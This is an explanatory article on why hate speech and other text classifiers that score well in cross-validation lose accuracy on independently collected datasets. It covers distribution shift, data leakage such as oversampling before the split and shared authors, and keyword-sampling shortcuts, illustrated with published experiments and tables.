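# Why text classifiers lose accuracy on datasets collected by other groups, and why cross-validation does not show it

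## What cross-validation estimates and what it leaves out

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, systems that flag hate speech on social media, and systems that look for prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) also counts sorting mail and grading homework as classification. Developers now usually build a text classifier by gathering texts, asking people to label each one, and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the program until its output agrees with the labels, rather than by writing the rules by hand.

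Text classifiers often do well on texts held back from their own training dataset and much worse on texts that another group collected for the same task. Researchers call this drop generalisation loss. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review by Yin and Zubiaga (2021), reports losses of more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in hate speech detection. Cross-validation, the usual check before publication, does not reveal the loss because it estimates performance on new texts from the same dataset.

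A labelled dataset, or corpus, is a collection of texts that one group gathered and labelled under one procedure. Most current classifiers begin as a language model already trained on a very large amount of unlabelled text, which the developer then trains further, or fine-tunes, on the labelled dataset. Older methods, such as logistic regression on word counts, train only on the labelled dataset. Cross-validation works the same way for both, because it uses only the predictions.

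Suppose a group has 1,000 comments from a news site, each labelled as an insult or not. A classifier could memorise all 1,000 labels, so testing it on the same comments would not show how well it classifies new ones. In five-fold cross-validation, the group randomly splits the comments into five folds of 200. It trains a classifier on folds 2 to 5 and tests it on fold 1, then repeats this with a new classifier for each of the other folds. Every comment then has one prediction, from a classifier that was not trained on it. The cross-validated accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. A single held-out test split also gives an in-domain score and takes less computation, because the group trains only one classifier.

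### The measures

Suppose the five classifiers together flag 180 comments, of which 150 are insults. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are insults, here 150/180 or 0.83. Recall is the share of insults that the classifiers flagged, here 150/200 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.79. Accuracy, the share of all comments with the right label, is 92%, but a program that flags nothing would reach 80%, because only 20% of the comments are insults. The share of positive cases, here 20%, is called the prevalence.

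Macro-averaged F1 corrects for this by computing F1 with each class in turn as the target and taking the plain mean. The F1 for the non-insults is 0.95, so the macro average is 0.87, while the program that flags nothing gets 0.44. In a three-class example from UMass Amherst lecture slides, the F1 scores are 0.80, 0.00 and 0.67. The macro average is 0.49 although accuracy is 0.60, because the class that the classifier misses entirely counts as much as the others. Slides from the University of Washington describe averaging precision and recall instead, and an F1 computed from those two averages would be 0.53 on the same example, so two papers can report different numbers under nearly the same name.

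Most classifiers give each text a score and flag the texts above a threshold. Two further measures evaluate how the scores rank the texts and need no threshold. One is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) defines it as an average over pairs of one positive and one negative case, where a pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. A random ranking gets 0.5. Because every pair has one case of each kind, AUC does not depend on prevalence. Under cross-validation, both cases in a pair must come from the same fold, so that the same classifier has scored both. In the example, with 40 insults in each fold, that leaves 32,000 of the 160,000 possible pairs.

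Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. It is calculated as the mean of the precision values at each true positive in the ranked list. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, 0.20 in the example, so the same value can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

### The distribution behind the score

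Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y its label. For the news-site comments, P represents the whole process that produced them, including the site and its readers, the months covered, how the comments were chosen, and the annotators and their instructions. Cross-validation assumes that the pairs are independent draws from P.

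Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, separate two things that a cross-validated score might estimate. One is the error of the particular classifier in hand on new pairs from P:

Err_XY = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where f is the classifier fitted to the training data (X, Y) and ℓ is a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The other is Err, the average of Err_XY over all the training sets of the same size that P might have produced. One would expect the score to estimate the first. For linear regression by least squares, Bates and colleagues proved that it is the better estimate of the second, the average over training sets that nobody collected. O'Connell and Speiser add the matter of size: the target is the expected performance of a model trained on as many cases as each training set contains, which in the example is 800 comments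 and not 1,000.

Even for P, the usual error bars are too narrow, because the folds share training data and the standard formula ignores the resulting correlation between their errors. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. Repeating the procedure with fresh shuffles helps only a little. O'Connell and Speiser split the variance of the score into a part due to the random division into folds and a part due to the sample itself, and repetition can average away only the first.

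When a second group collects its own comments and labels them for insults, its dataset follows a different distribution, Q. The useful quantity is then the error of the first group's classifier on pairs drawn from Q. The cross-validated score depends only on the pairs drawn from P and the random shuffle, so it is the same whatever Q is, while the error on Q may be anything from near zero to near one. More folds, more shuffles or a larger sample from P will estimate the error on P more precisely, but will not reduce the uncertainty about the error on Q.

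Only an assumption or a measurement that links the two distributions can close the gap. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the classical form of such a link:

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q),

where d is a distance between distributions, such as the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that P and Q assign to any one event. The inequality is true and of little practical help. Estimating d takes a sample from Q, and the bound is usually so loose that it permits almost any accuracy.

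The cross-validated score is thus a sound estimate of performance on P, within its error bars. Readers are mistaken if they take it for accuracy at "detecting insults", because that task has no single distribution to sample from.

### Three ways for two datasets to differ

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

These factors produce three kinds of difference between P and Q. First, the texts may differ, so that P(x) and Q(x) are unequal. The hate speech and abuse datasets listed in Yin and Zubiaga's review, for example, include texts from Twitter, Wikipedia talk pages, Fox News comments and Usenet. This difference can cause errors because training constrains the classifier only on the kinds of text that P supplies, and it has to extrapolate to others. A change in the texts alone would not harm individual predictions if the classifier had learned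 P(y|x) exactly for every possible text, but no finite dataset allows that.

Two datasets may also label the same text differently, so that P(y|x) and Q(y|x) are unequal. In the same list, the positive labels are "racism" and "sexism" in one dataset, "toxic" in another, and "attacking" in a third. A rude remark about a politician could be positive under one scheme and negative under another, in which case no classifier can label it correctly under both.

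Finally, the share of positives may differ, so that P(y) and Q(y) are unequal. This is easily mistaken for a change in labelling. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in insults as in other comments. If 20% of comments are insults, half of the comments containing the phrase are insults. If only 2% are insults, Bayes' rule gives about 8%. The annotators may apply the same standard in both datasets, but a classifier that depends on the phrase will raise mostly false alarms in the second. Real pairs of datasets usually differ in all three ways, so it is hard to tell how much of an observed loss comes from each.

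### Tests that use a second dataset

The direct remedy is to measure performance on Q. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target, which a different group collected independently. They calculate the loss by subtracting the cross-dataset score from either the source dataset's in-domain score or the score of a classifier trained on the target, and the size of the loss depends on which they use. The test estimates the error on only one Q, and the result may be quite different for another target.

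Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses each of the datasets D₁ to D_M in turn as the target and trains on all the others. This resembles cross-validation with whole datasets as folds, but it differs from pooling the M datasets, shuffling them and running ordinary cross-validation. In the pooled version, P is the mixture of all M datasets, and each test fold holds texts from sources that also supplied training texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the two procedures on classifiers for malicious prompts. For a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the ROC AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on a held-out test set and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means the classifier wrongly ordered about 4 in 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt in cross-validation, and about 88 in 1,000 in leave-one-dataset-out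 testing.

### The re-created CIFAR-10 test set

Datasets from separate groups differ in many ways, so the loss of accuracy could come from carelessness or from tasks that only look alike. An image recognition experiment bears on this, because the researchers did all they could to make Q equal to P. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, and for about a decade it was a standard benchmark in computer vision. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for it, which they described in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and again in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

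The team went back to the larger image collection that CIFAR-10 came from and drew new pictures for the same search keywords in the same proportions. One author did the job of the original student labellers, using their instruction sheet, and a second reviewed the choices, as the original researchers had done. The team removed near-duplicates, which left about 2,000 images, and ran no classifier on them until the set was complete.

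They then tested whether cross-validation on the old data could have predicted the result. They divided the 50,000 old training images into five parts, trained on four parts plus the old test set, and tested on the fifth. For one VGG model, a widely used type of convolutional network, accuracy on the five splits ranged from 93.5% to 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the old test set. On the new test set, accuracy was 84.9% (95% confidence interval 83.2% to 86.4%). Accuracy fell 8.7 points from the old test set to the new one, more than doubling the error rate, while the splits differed from one another by at most half a point.

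Sampling error could account for only a little over one percentage point of the lost accuracy. The evidence also does not favour overfitting to the old test images through years of tuning, which many people had expected to be the cause. Models were as accurate on held-out training images as on the old test images, and models with higher accuracy on the old set lost less on the new one, whereas heavy tuning should have produced the reverse. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution had shifted, and suspected small variations in human annotation. The shift was hard to detect. A network they trained to tell old test images from new ones reached at most 53.1% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%, and nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from both sets did no worse on the new ones. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) later used a more sensitive method and detected a clear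 statistical difference between the two sets.

Later work has qualified the finding. The 2019 paper also re-created ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, and reported an average accuracy drop of 11.7 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that drop to the matching procedure. The 2019 team had matched new images to old ones by how often annotators accepted the label, and noise in those acceptance rates let in harder images. Correcting for this reduced the average drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The ImageNet models therefore look less brittle, but held-out scores are no safer to rely on, since a slight, unintended change in selection was enough to move accuracy by several points.

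The other qualification is that the order of models tends to carry over between datasets, although their absolute accuracies do not. Moritz Hardt makes this generalisation in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, based on results like those of Miller and colleagues. They tested 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on the new images and found that, after a rescaling of both axes, old and new accuracy lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.995. Knowing the order may be enough to choose between two classifiers, but someone who must know how many false alarms to expect needs the absolute level, and fitting the line takes labelled data from Q. The order also does not always carry over. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-domain accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue images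 from a hospital absent from the training data.

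## Faults within one dataset that raise the cross-validated score

The cross-validated scores on CIFAR-10 were sound estimates for the old data, and the loss appeared only on new images. Many published scores for text classifiers are too high even for their own dataset, because information about the test texts reached the classifier during training. Researchers call this leakage. It complicates any cross-dataset test, since the fall from a leaky score has two parts:

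reported score − cross-dataset score = (reported score − clean in-domain score) + (clean in-domain score − cross-dataset score).

The first bracket is an evaluation error, which a correct split removes. The second is the generalisation loss, which remains however carefully the group splits its data.

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) measured how much procedural faults had raised the scores of two neural systems with the best published results on tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues had reported an F1 of 93% in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar had reported 94% in 2018. Both systems used a dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy of about 16,000 tweets, each labelled sexist, racist or neither. Some tweets had since disappeared from Twitter, and Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949, of which 4,839 were hateful. They first reproduced both scores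 with the original code. Then they corrected one step in each procedure, left the other settings alone, and ran the systems again.

### Learning features from the test texts

In the first phase of the system by Badjatiya and colleagues, a neural network learns to predict the three labels and assigns every word a vector of 200 numbers, called an embedding. The second phase averages the vectors of the words in each tweet and trains a set of decision trees to predict the label from that average. The original code applied ten-fold cross-validation to the second phase only. The first phase had already used every tweet and its label, including the tweets later used as test cases.

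If the network learns its word vectors from the whole dataset, the test labels reach the trees through those vectors. This is easy to overlook because the trees never train on a test tweet. Suppose an unusual word occurs in only one tweet, which is labelled sexist. The network can reduce its error by moving that word's vector towards those of other words from sexist tweets. The average of the tweet's word vectors then already lies on the sexist side when the tweet appears in a test fold. When Arango and colleagues learned the vectors from the training folds alone, macro-averaged F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. The sexist class was affected most, with recall falling from 87.5% to 47.8%.

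Other steps that developers fit to a whole dataset do much less harm. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran leaky and clean versions of the same procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets. Steps such as rescaling each column with statistics from all the rows, including the test rows, never raised ROC AUC by as much as 0.005. This is probably because rescaling estimates only a couple of numbers per column and ignores the labels, whereas the network above fitted 200 numbers per word to the labels. Roth does not settle whether the figures apply to text.

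In the same experiments, the habit of training one model with several random seeds and reporting the best test score had a larger effect, though it involves no faulty code. It raised AUC by 0.045 on average, but the effect disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 cases.

### Copying the rare class before the split

Hateful tweets are a minority of the dataset Agrawal and Awekar used, and a learning algorithm can keep its error low while neglecting a minority. A common remedy is oversampling, which adds copies of the rarer texts to the training data. Agrawal and Awekar included every hateful tweet three times, but their code did this before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied tweets only within the training folds, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

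They also estimated how much a program could gain from the copies alone. They assumed that tripling makes the two classes equal in size, that 15% of the enlarged dataset goes to the test set, and that the program calls a test tweet hateful only if it finds an identical one in the training set. The chance that a tweet has copies on both sides is

3(0.15)(0.85)² + 3(0.15)²(0.85) ≈ 0.38.

They took the program's recall on hateful tweets to be 38%, which gives an F1 of 55% for that class, 76% for the other class and 66% on average.

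The probability is correct, but it is not the recall. It is a share of all hateful tweets, including the 61% whose three copies all fall in the training set and which therefore never enter the test. Recall is a share of the copies in the test set. Such a copy lacks a twin in training only if both of the other copies also went to the test set, which happens with probability 0.15², or about 2%. Recall is then

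1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98.

For 1,000 hateful tweets, for example, about 450 copies go to the test set, and about 440 of those also have a copy in the training set. A program that only looked up copies would therefore have an F1 of about 99% on both classes, higher than the published 94%. Arango and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their assumptions and implies a much worse leak than their paper suggests. The program's 98% recall on hateful tweets also fits the results of the faulty procedure, in which recall was 96% on racist tweets and 97% on sexist ones. After the correction, recall was 81% and 77%.

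Memorised copies explain only part of the fall. Oversampling before the split also triples the hateful tweets in the test set, which triples the correct detections but adds no false alarms from non-hateful tweets. In the corrected run, precision on the sexist class was 74.0%. If all the false alarms came from non-hateful tweets, tripling the sexist tweets would raise precision to 3(74)/(3(74) + 26), or about 90%, and F1 from 75.5 to about 83. This increase does not require any tweet to have copies in both the training and test sets.

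### The same authors in training and test

The corrected scores of 73.1 and 79.6 still came from a random split of tweets, and a few accounts wrote many of the racist and sexist tweets in this dataset. Arango and colleagues found that eight of the 1,590 accounts wrote all the racist tweets, and one of those eight wrote 96% of them. Another account wrote 44% of the sexist tweets. A random split puts tweets by each of these two accounts in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognising two people, whether from their phrasing or from the topic words they often use.

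To show how much this could raise the score, Arango and colleagues considered a hypothetical rule that ignores the words and labels everything from the first account racist, everything from the second sexist, and everything else neither. They reported an F1 of 87% for this rule, for both the macro average and the micro average. The micro average pools the decisions on all classes and equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label.

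Their stated shares give slightly different figures. Of every 100 tweets, 20 are sexist, 12 racist and 68 neither. The rule correctly labels 8.8 of the sexist tweets and 11.5 of the racist ones. If the two accounts posted nothing else, it wrongly flags no tweets, and its accuracy, which equals its micro F1, is 88%. The F1 scores are 0.61 for sexist, 0.98 for racist and 0.92 for neither, so macro F1 is 84%. Weighting the mean by class size gives the published 87%. The paper labels its averages "micro", but they are weighted in this way. Even at 84%, the rule scores above both corrected systems.

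The direct test is to keep all of each author's tweets on one side of the split. Arango and colleagues divided the accounts in three ways, each time training on some of the most prolific accounts and testing on accounts that were not in the training set. With the labels merged into hateful and not hateful, macro F1 averaged 43.9 for the system by Badjatiya and colleagues and 34.9 for the system by Agrawal and Awekar, which found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. A program that flagged nothing would have an average macro F1 of about 32 on the same three test sets.

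Those figures probably overstate the effect of author overlap. Moving one prolific account to the test set removes a large part of the sexist examples from the training data, so the classifier also has less to learn from. The mix of classes changes too, since hateful tweets were about a third of the whole dataset but 59% and 66% of two of the test sets. The most prolific racist account stayed in training every time, so the experiment mainly tests detection of sexist tweets. It still shows that a random split of this dataset gives almost no information about performance on new authors.

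### The corrected systems on a second dataset

Arango and colleagues then trained both systems on the full Waseem and Hovy dataset and tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a research competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. The systems had macro F1 scores of 47.5 and 47.2, and they found 12.5% and 13.2% of the hateful tweets. Their accuracy was about 60%, compared with 58% for labeling every tweet as not hateful.

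The score of the system by Badjatiya and colleagues falls 45.6 points, from 93.1 to 47.5. Leakage through the word vectors accounts for 20.0 of those points, leaving 25.6. The other system's score falls 47.3 points, and oversampling before the split accounts for 14.9 of them, leaving 32.4. This breakdown is rough because the in-domain scores are for three classes and the SemEval scores for two, and because the remaining points still include whatever the systems had gained from recognising authors.

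To reduce that last effect, Arango and colleagues capped the dataset at 250 tweets per author in each class. This left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful, but a few accounts still dominated the hateful class. So they added the hateful tweets from a dataset by Davidson and colleagues, who had searched Twitter for words from a hate speech lexicon and paid crowd workers to label the tweets they found. The combined dataset had 7,006 tweets, 2,920 of them hateful. *You Are What You Tweet*, a 2020 study of user profiles, counted 734 authors who had written at least one hateful tweet in the combined dataset, compared with 443 in Waseem and Hovy's.

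| Training data | Test data | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, original procedure | Held-out folds, three classes | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy, corrected procedure | Held-out folds, three classes | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Same dataset, unseen authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | SemEval 2019 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Capped and combined | Held-out folds, unseen authors | 78.4 | 75.8 |
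| Capped and combined | SemEval 2019 | 51.6 | 54.1 |

*Macro-averaged F1, from Arango and colleagues. Rows without a note have two classes.*

Training on the combined dataset raised the two systems' macro F1 on SemEval by 4 and 7 points. Their F1 on the hateful class rose from about 21 to 52.8 and 62.3, which Arango and colleagues present as evidence that the distribution of authors matters. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every SemEval tweet hateful would get an F1 of 59 on that class. The retrained systems flagged far more tweets, and their accuracy fell to 51.7% and 55.5%, lower than a program that flagged nothing would get. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the cap, because the new training data had a different source and a higher share of hateful tweets (42%, up from 32%).

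The last two rows of the table are more informative about generalisation loss because their in-domain score is free of all the faults described so far, including shared authors. The scores on SemEval are still 27 and 22 points lower. The extended version of *Hate Speech Detection is not as Easy as you may Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2021) adds cross-lingual baseline experiments on English and Spanish datasets.

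### Splitting by author, thread or time

A grouped split fixes the problem of shared authors by assigning all of an author's texts to the same fold, so that no author appears in both training and test. The same method works with discussion threads, where replies quote one another and share a subject. The developer runs steps that learn from the data, such as oversampling or fitting word vectors, after the split and only on the training folds. A split by time trains on earlier texts and tests on later ones, which matches how a classifier is used. In Roth's tabular datasets with real change over time, random cross-validation overstated AUC by 0.023 on average.

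Splitting by author probably lowers the score less when no author wrote much of the dataset. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) trained a logistic regression on 13 features, such as the rate of first-person pronouns, to separate posts in anxiety forums on Reddit from posts in general ones. The anxiety posts came from 86,880 people, most of whom had written one or two. With so few posts per person, a classifier could have learned little about any one author even from a random split, and this one had little capacity to memorise anyone's style. With a split by author, its F1 was 89.3. However, the general posts lacked consistent author identifiers, so some of their authors may have appeared in both the training and test data.

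A developer also has to decide which kind of new text the score should represent. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compares the options for a system that sorts purchase records into categories. Purchasers order the same items repeatedly, so a random split puts identical descriptions in both the training and test sets. On one dataset, a fine-tuned language model reached 43.8% accuracy with a random split and 40.4% with a split that kept identical items together. For models that learn from word features, the random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points.

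A split by time also gave 40.4%, an average of 53.1% on items that had appeared in training and 27.1% on new ones. The time split keeps repeated orders, which the grouped split removes, because they are a real part of future purchases. For a developer who expects mostly new items, the 27.1% is the relevant figure.

All of these splits depend on information that published datasets often lack. Davidson and colleagues privately gave Arango and colleagues author information. The SemEval organisers refused a similar request, citing privacy law, and argued that detection should be about language, not users. Without identifiers, nobody outside the original team can check whether the same people wrote both the training and test texts.

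### Copies and near-copies

A developer can find some of the overlap between training and test data by comparing the texts themselves. A standard search for near-duplicates breaks each text into overlapping five-word sequences and compares two texts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash shortens each set of sequences to a small signature, which makes the search feasible for hundreds of thousands of texts. The developer then removes any test text whose similarity to a training text exceeds a threshold, often 0.8.

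This search misses many reworded copies. A 100-word post has 96 five-word sequences, and replacing three widely spaced words changes 15 of them. The original and the copy then share 81 of their 111 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.73, which is too low for the search to flag the copy.

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage between training and test records in a collection of 262,276 Reddit records in four categories: anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. Of these, 149,195 were original posts. The rest were copies, made by substituting synonyms and deleting random words to enlarge the smaller categories. Schizophrenia had 500 original posts and 34,500 copies. After a random split, a near-duplicate search flagged 29.1% of the test records. Boulila and colleagues then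 matched each copy to its most similar original, and found that 50.2% of the test records were in the same family (an original and its copies) as a training record. Among the test records that the search did not flag, the figure was 30.0%.

They therefore split the original posts first, then kept only the copies of training posts and put them in the training set. Near-duplicates fell to 0.4% of the test posts. F1 on schizophrenia was between 0.62 and 0.77, compared with nearly 1 when copies are spread across the split. The error bars were wide because only 75 test posts remained. The merged collection had not kept author names, thread identifiers or dates, so the training and test posts may still overlap in author, thread or date.

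The fault in Agrawal and Awekar's code also continues to appear. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, examined a common way of handling long Reddit posts, which cuts each post into chunks, oversamples the rarer categories and only then divides the data. Pieces of one post, and exact copies of those pieces, land on both sides. They compared this with a split by post that came before everything else:

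| Classifier | Chunks and copies made before the split | Posts split first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.960 | 0.670 |

*Macro-averaged F1 on six categories, from Hammad and Rababah.*

The leak raised some classifiers' scores more than others. Boosted trees led logistic regression by 27 points in the leaky evaluation but by only about 1 point in the clean one, and the support vector machine fell from second place to last. Classifiers differ in how well they can memorise individual cases. Roth found the same pattern after duplicating 10% of the rows in tabular data, with decision trees gaining most and naive Bayes, a very simple model, gaining least. A leaky comparison can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong classifier, even for the dataset at hand.

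A large overlap between training and test sets may raise the score only slightly. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Nearly all the real articles named the news agency that had published them, and each article's topic field revealed its label. Removing the duplicates, the agency's name and the topic field together lowered a linear classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981.

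Verma then tested classifiers trained on the cleaned collection on LIAR, an independent set of short political claims labeled by fact-checkers. ROC AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 of a random ranking, and no classifier beat always predicting the more common label. Single claims are harder to classify than full articles, which may explain some of the fall. Leakage cannot explain much of the fall, because a classifier without access to any of the three leaks still scored 0.98 on its own dataset.

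## How the way texts are collected creates cues that do not transfer

Datasets begin to differ when each group chooses which texts to label. In abuse and hate speech detection, groups rarely label a random sample, and the way they search for abusive posts can turn ordinary words into predictors of abuse.

### Why groups search for abusive posts

Founta and colleagues estimated in 2018 that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a group that wants 1,000 abusive tweets from a random sample must label between 33,000 and a million. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues paid crowd workers about $5,000 to label 9,667 tweets, with three workers labelling each. At that price, labelling enough tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones would cost between $17,000 and $517,000.

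Most groups therefore use focused sampling, which means collecting texts by keyword, topic or user to find more positive cases. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and counted 73 that used keywords or hashtags, 26 that used pages or accounts likely to attract hate, and 25 that used the posts of particular users. Seven relied on scores from an existing classifier, and 47 combined several methods. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection for 15 African languages, still uses long keyword lists, extended with crowdsourced terms, along with some tweets that native speakers gathered by hand.

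A milder method, near-random sampling, starts from a random sample and adds posts likely to be abusive, such as comments by users the site has blocked for personal attacks. The random part keeps the mix of subjects close to the platform's.

### From a search term to a shortcut

Suppose a group looks for sexist posts by searching for a phrase that people often use to complain about female football commentators. The search returns 600 posts, all mentioning football, and annotators label 400 of them abusive. Other searches add 1,400 posts on unrelated subjects, of which 140 are abusive. In the finished dataset, 67% of the posts containing "football" are abusive, against 10% of the rest. A learning algorithm will treat the word as a sign of abuse because doing so lowers its error.

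Suppose also that 100,000 posts on the whole platform mention football and 1,000 of those, or 1%, are abusive. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

P(abusive | word, selected) = P(abusive | word) × P(selected | word, abusive) / P(selected | word).

The search found 600 of the 100,000 football posts, including 400 of the 1,000 abusive ones. Abusive posts therefore make up 67% of the football posts it found (0.01 × 0.4/0.006 = 0.67), compared with 1% of all football posts. This makes the word "football" a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task at large.

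A classifier that relies on the word "football" to detect abuse scores well in cross-validation. A random split puts posts from the same search in every fold, so the word predicts abuse equally well in the test and training folds.

Searching for posts to include in a dataset can make a classifier less accurate elsewhere even when annotators label every post correctly. A search that selects posts only by their words does not change any post's correct label, so the probability of a label given the text, P(y|x), is the same in the dataset as on the platform. Only the distribution of texts, P(x), differs. This harms a classifier that adds up evidence from single words, because it relies on how often each word occurs in abusive posts, and that frequency changes with the mix of posts.

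The shortcut also depends on the searches returning different amounts of abuse. If the other 1,400 posts had included plenty of harmless talk about football, the word would have been of little use to the classifier.

### Six datasets and one classifier

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for such words in six widely used datasets. They ran one classifier, FastText, on all six because earlier papers had used different classifiers and measures. FastText represents a text by the average of its word vectors, so it depends largely on vocabulary. They merged each dataset's labels into abuse and no abuse, and computed macro-averaged F1 by ten-fold cross-validation.

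| Dataset | Source | Posts | Sampling | Abusive | Explicit, among abusive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | Near-random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | Near-random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Mixed | 1,525 | Near-random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Mixed | 3,438 | Focused | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | Focused | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
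| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | Focused | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

*The six datasets, from Wiegand and colleagues. "Waseem" is the Waseem and Hovy dataset of sexist and racist tweets.*

An abusive post counts as explicit here if it contains at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. Implicit abuse uses other means, such as sarcasm or stereotypes, so a word-based classifier has less to learn from. As expected, F1 is lower on datasets with a smaller share of explicit abuse, except on Waseem, where F1 is 80.5 even though fewer than half of the abusive posts are explicit.

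To find out why, the team ranked words by pointwise mutual information with the abusive class,

PMI(w, abuse) = log [P(abuse | w) / P(abuse)],

which is large when a word occurs mostly in abusive posts. They compared Waseem with Founta, because both consist of tweets. On Founta the top ten words are all swear words, slurs or insults such as "idiot". On Waseem the list starts with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and also includes "sport" and "driver". Waseem and Hovy's searches had brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, and a large share of those were sexist.

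The other focused datasets have similar cues. In Warner, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the strongest predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media, and almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts. In Kumar, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid are strongly associated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained FastText on Waseem and ran it on 500 random tweets that contained the word "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive. Manual inspection found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 of the 350 flags were false alarms. The test shows that the classifier relied on those words, but it does not give the error rate on tweets in general, because every tweet was chosen to contain one of them.

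They also repeated the cross-validation after deleting words from Waseem. Without the 17 words that Waseem and Hovy had searched for, F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3. Without 25 topic words, which the team picked from the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse because they seemed to have nothing to do with it, F1 fell to 74.7. Deleting about 0.2% of the vocabulary lowered F1 by almost six points. The remaining score may still be inflated, because the cut-off at 100 words was arbitrary and a classifier could still have recognised the few accounts that wrote most of the hateful tweets.

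### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Words that predict abuse only in the Waseem dataset should help little on other datasets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | *88.2* | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | *87.3* | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
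| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | *83.3* | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | *71.8* | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | *80.5* | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | *70.4* |

*Macro-averaged F1, from Wiegand and colleagues. Columns are test datasets. Figures in italics are cross-validated scores on the training dataset.*

Classifiers trained on one near-random dataset and tested on another have an average F1 of 77 over the six pairs, about 9 points below their cross-validated scores. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments does almost as well on Founta's tweets as one trained on those tweets. Among the focused datasets, the average is 58, about 16 points below cross-validated scores that were already lower. The classifier trained on Waseem drops the most, by 19 to 27 points depending on the test dataset, and loses its advantage over those trained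 on the other two focused datasets.

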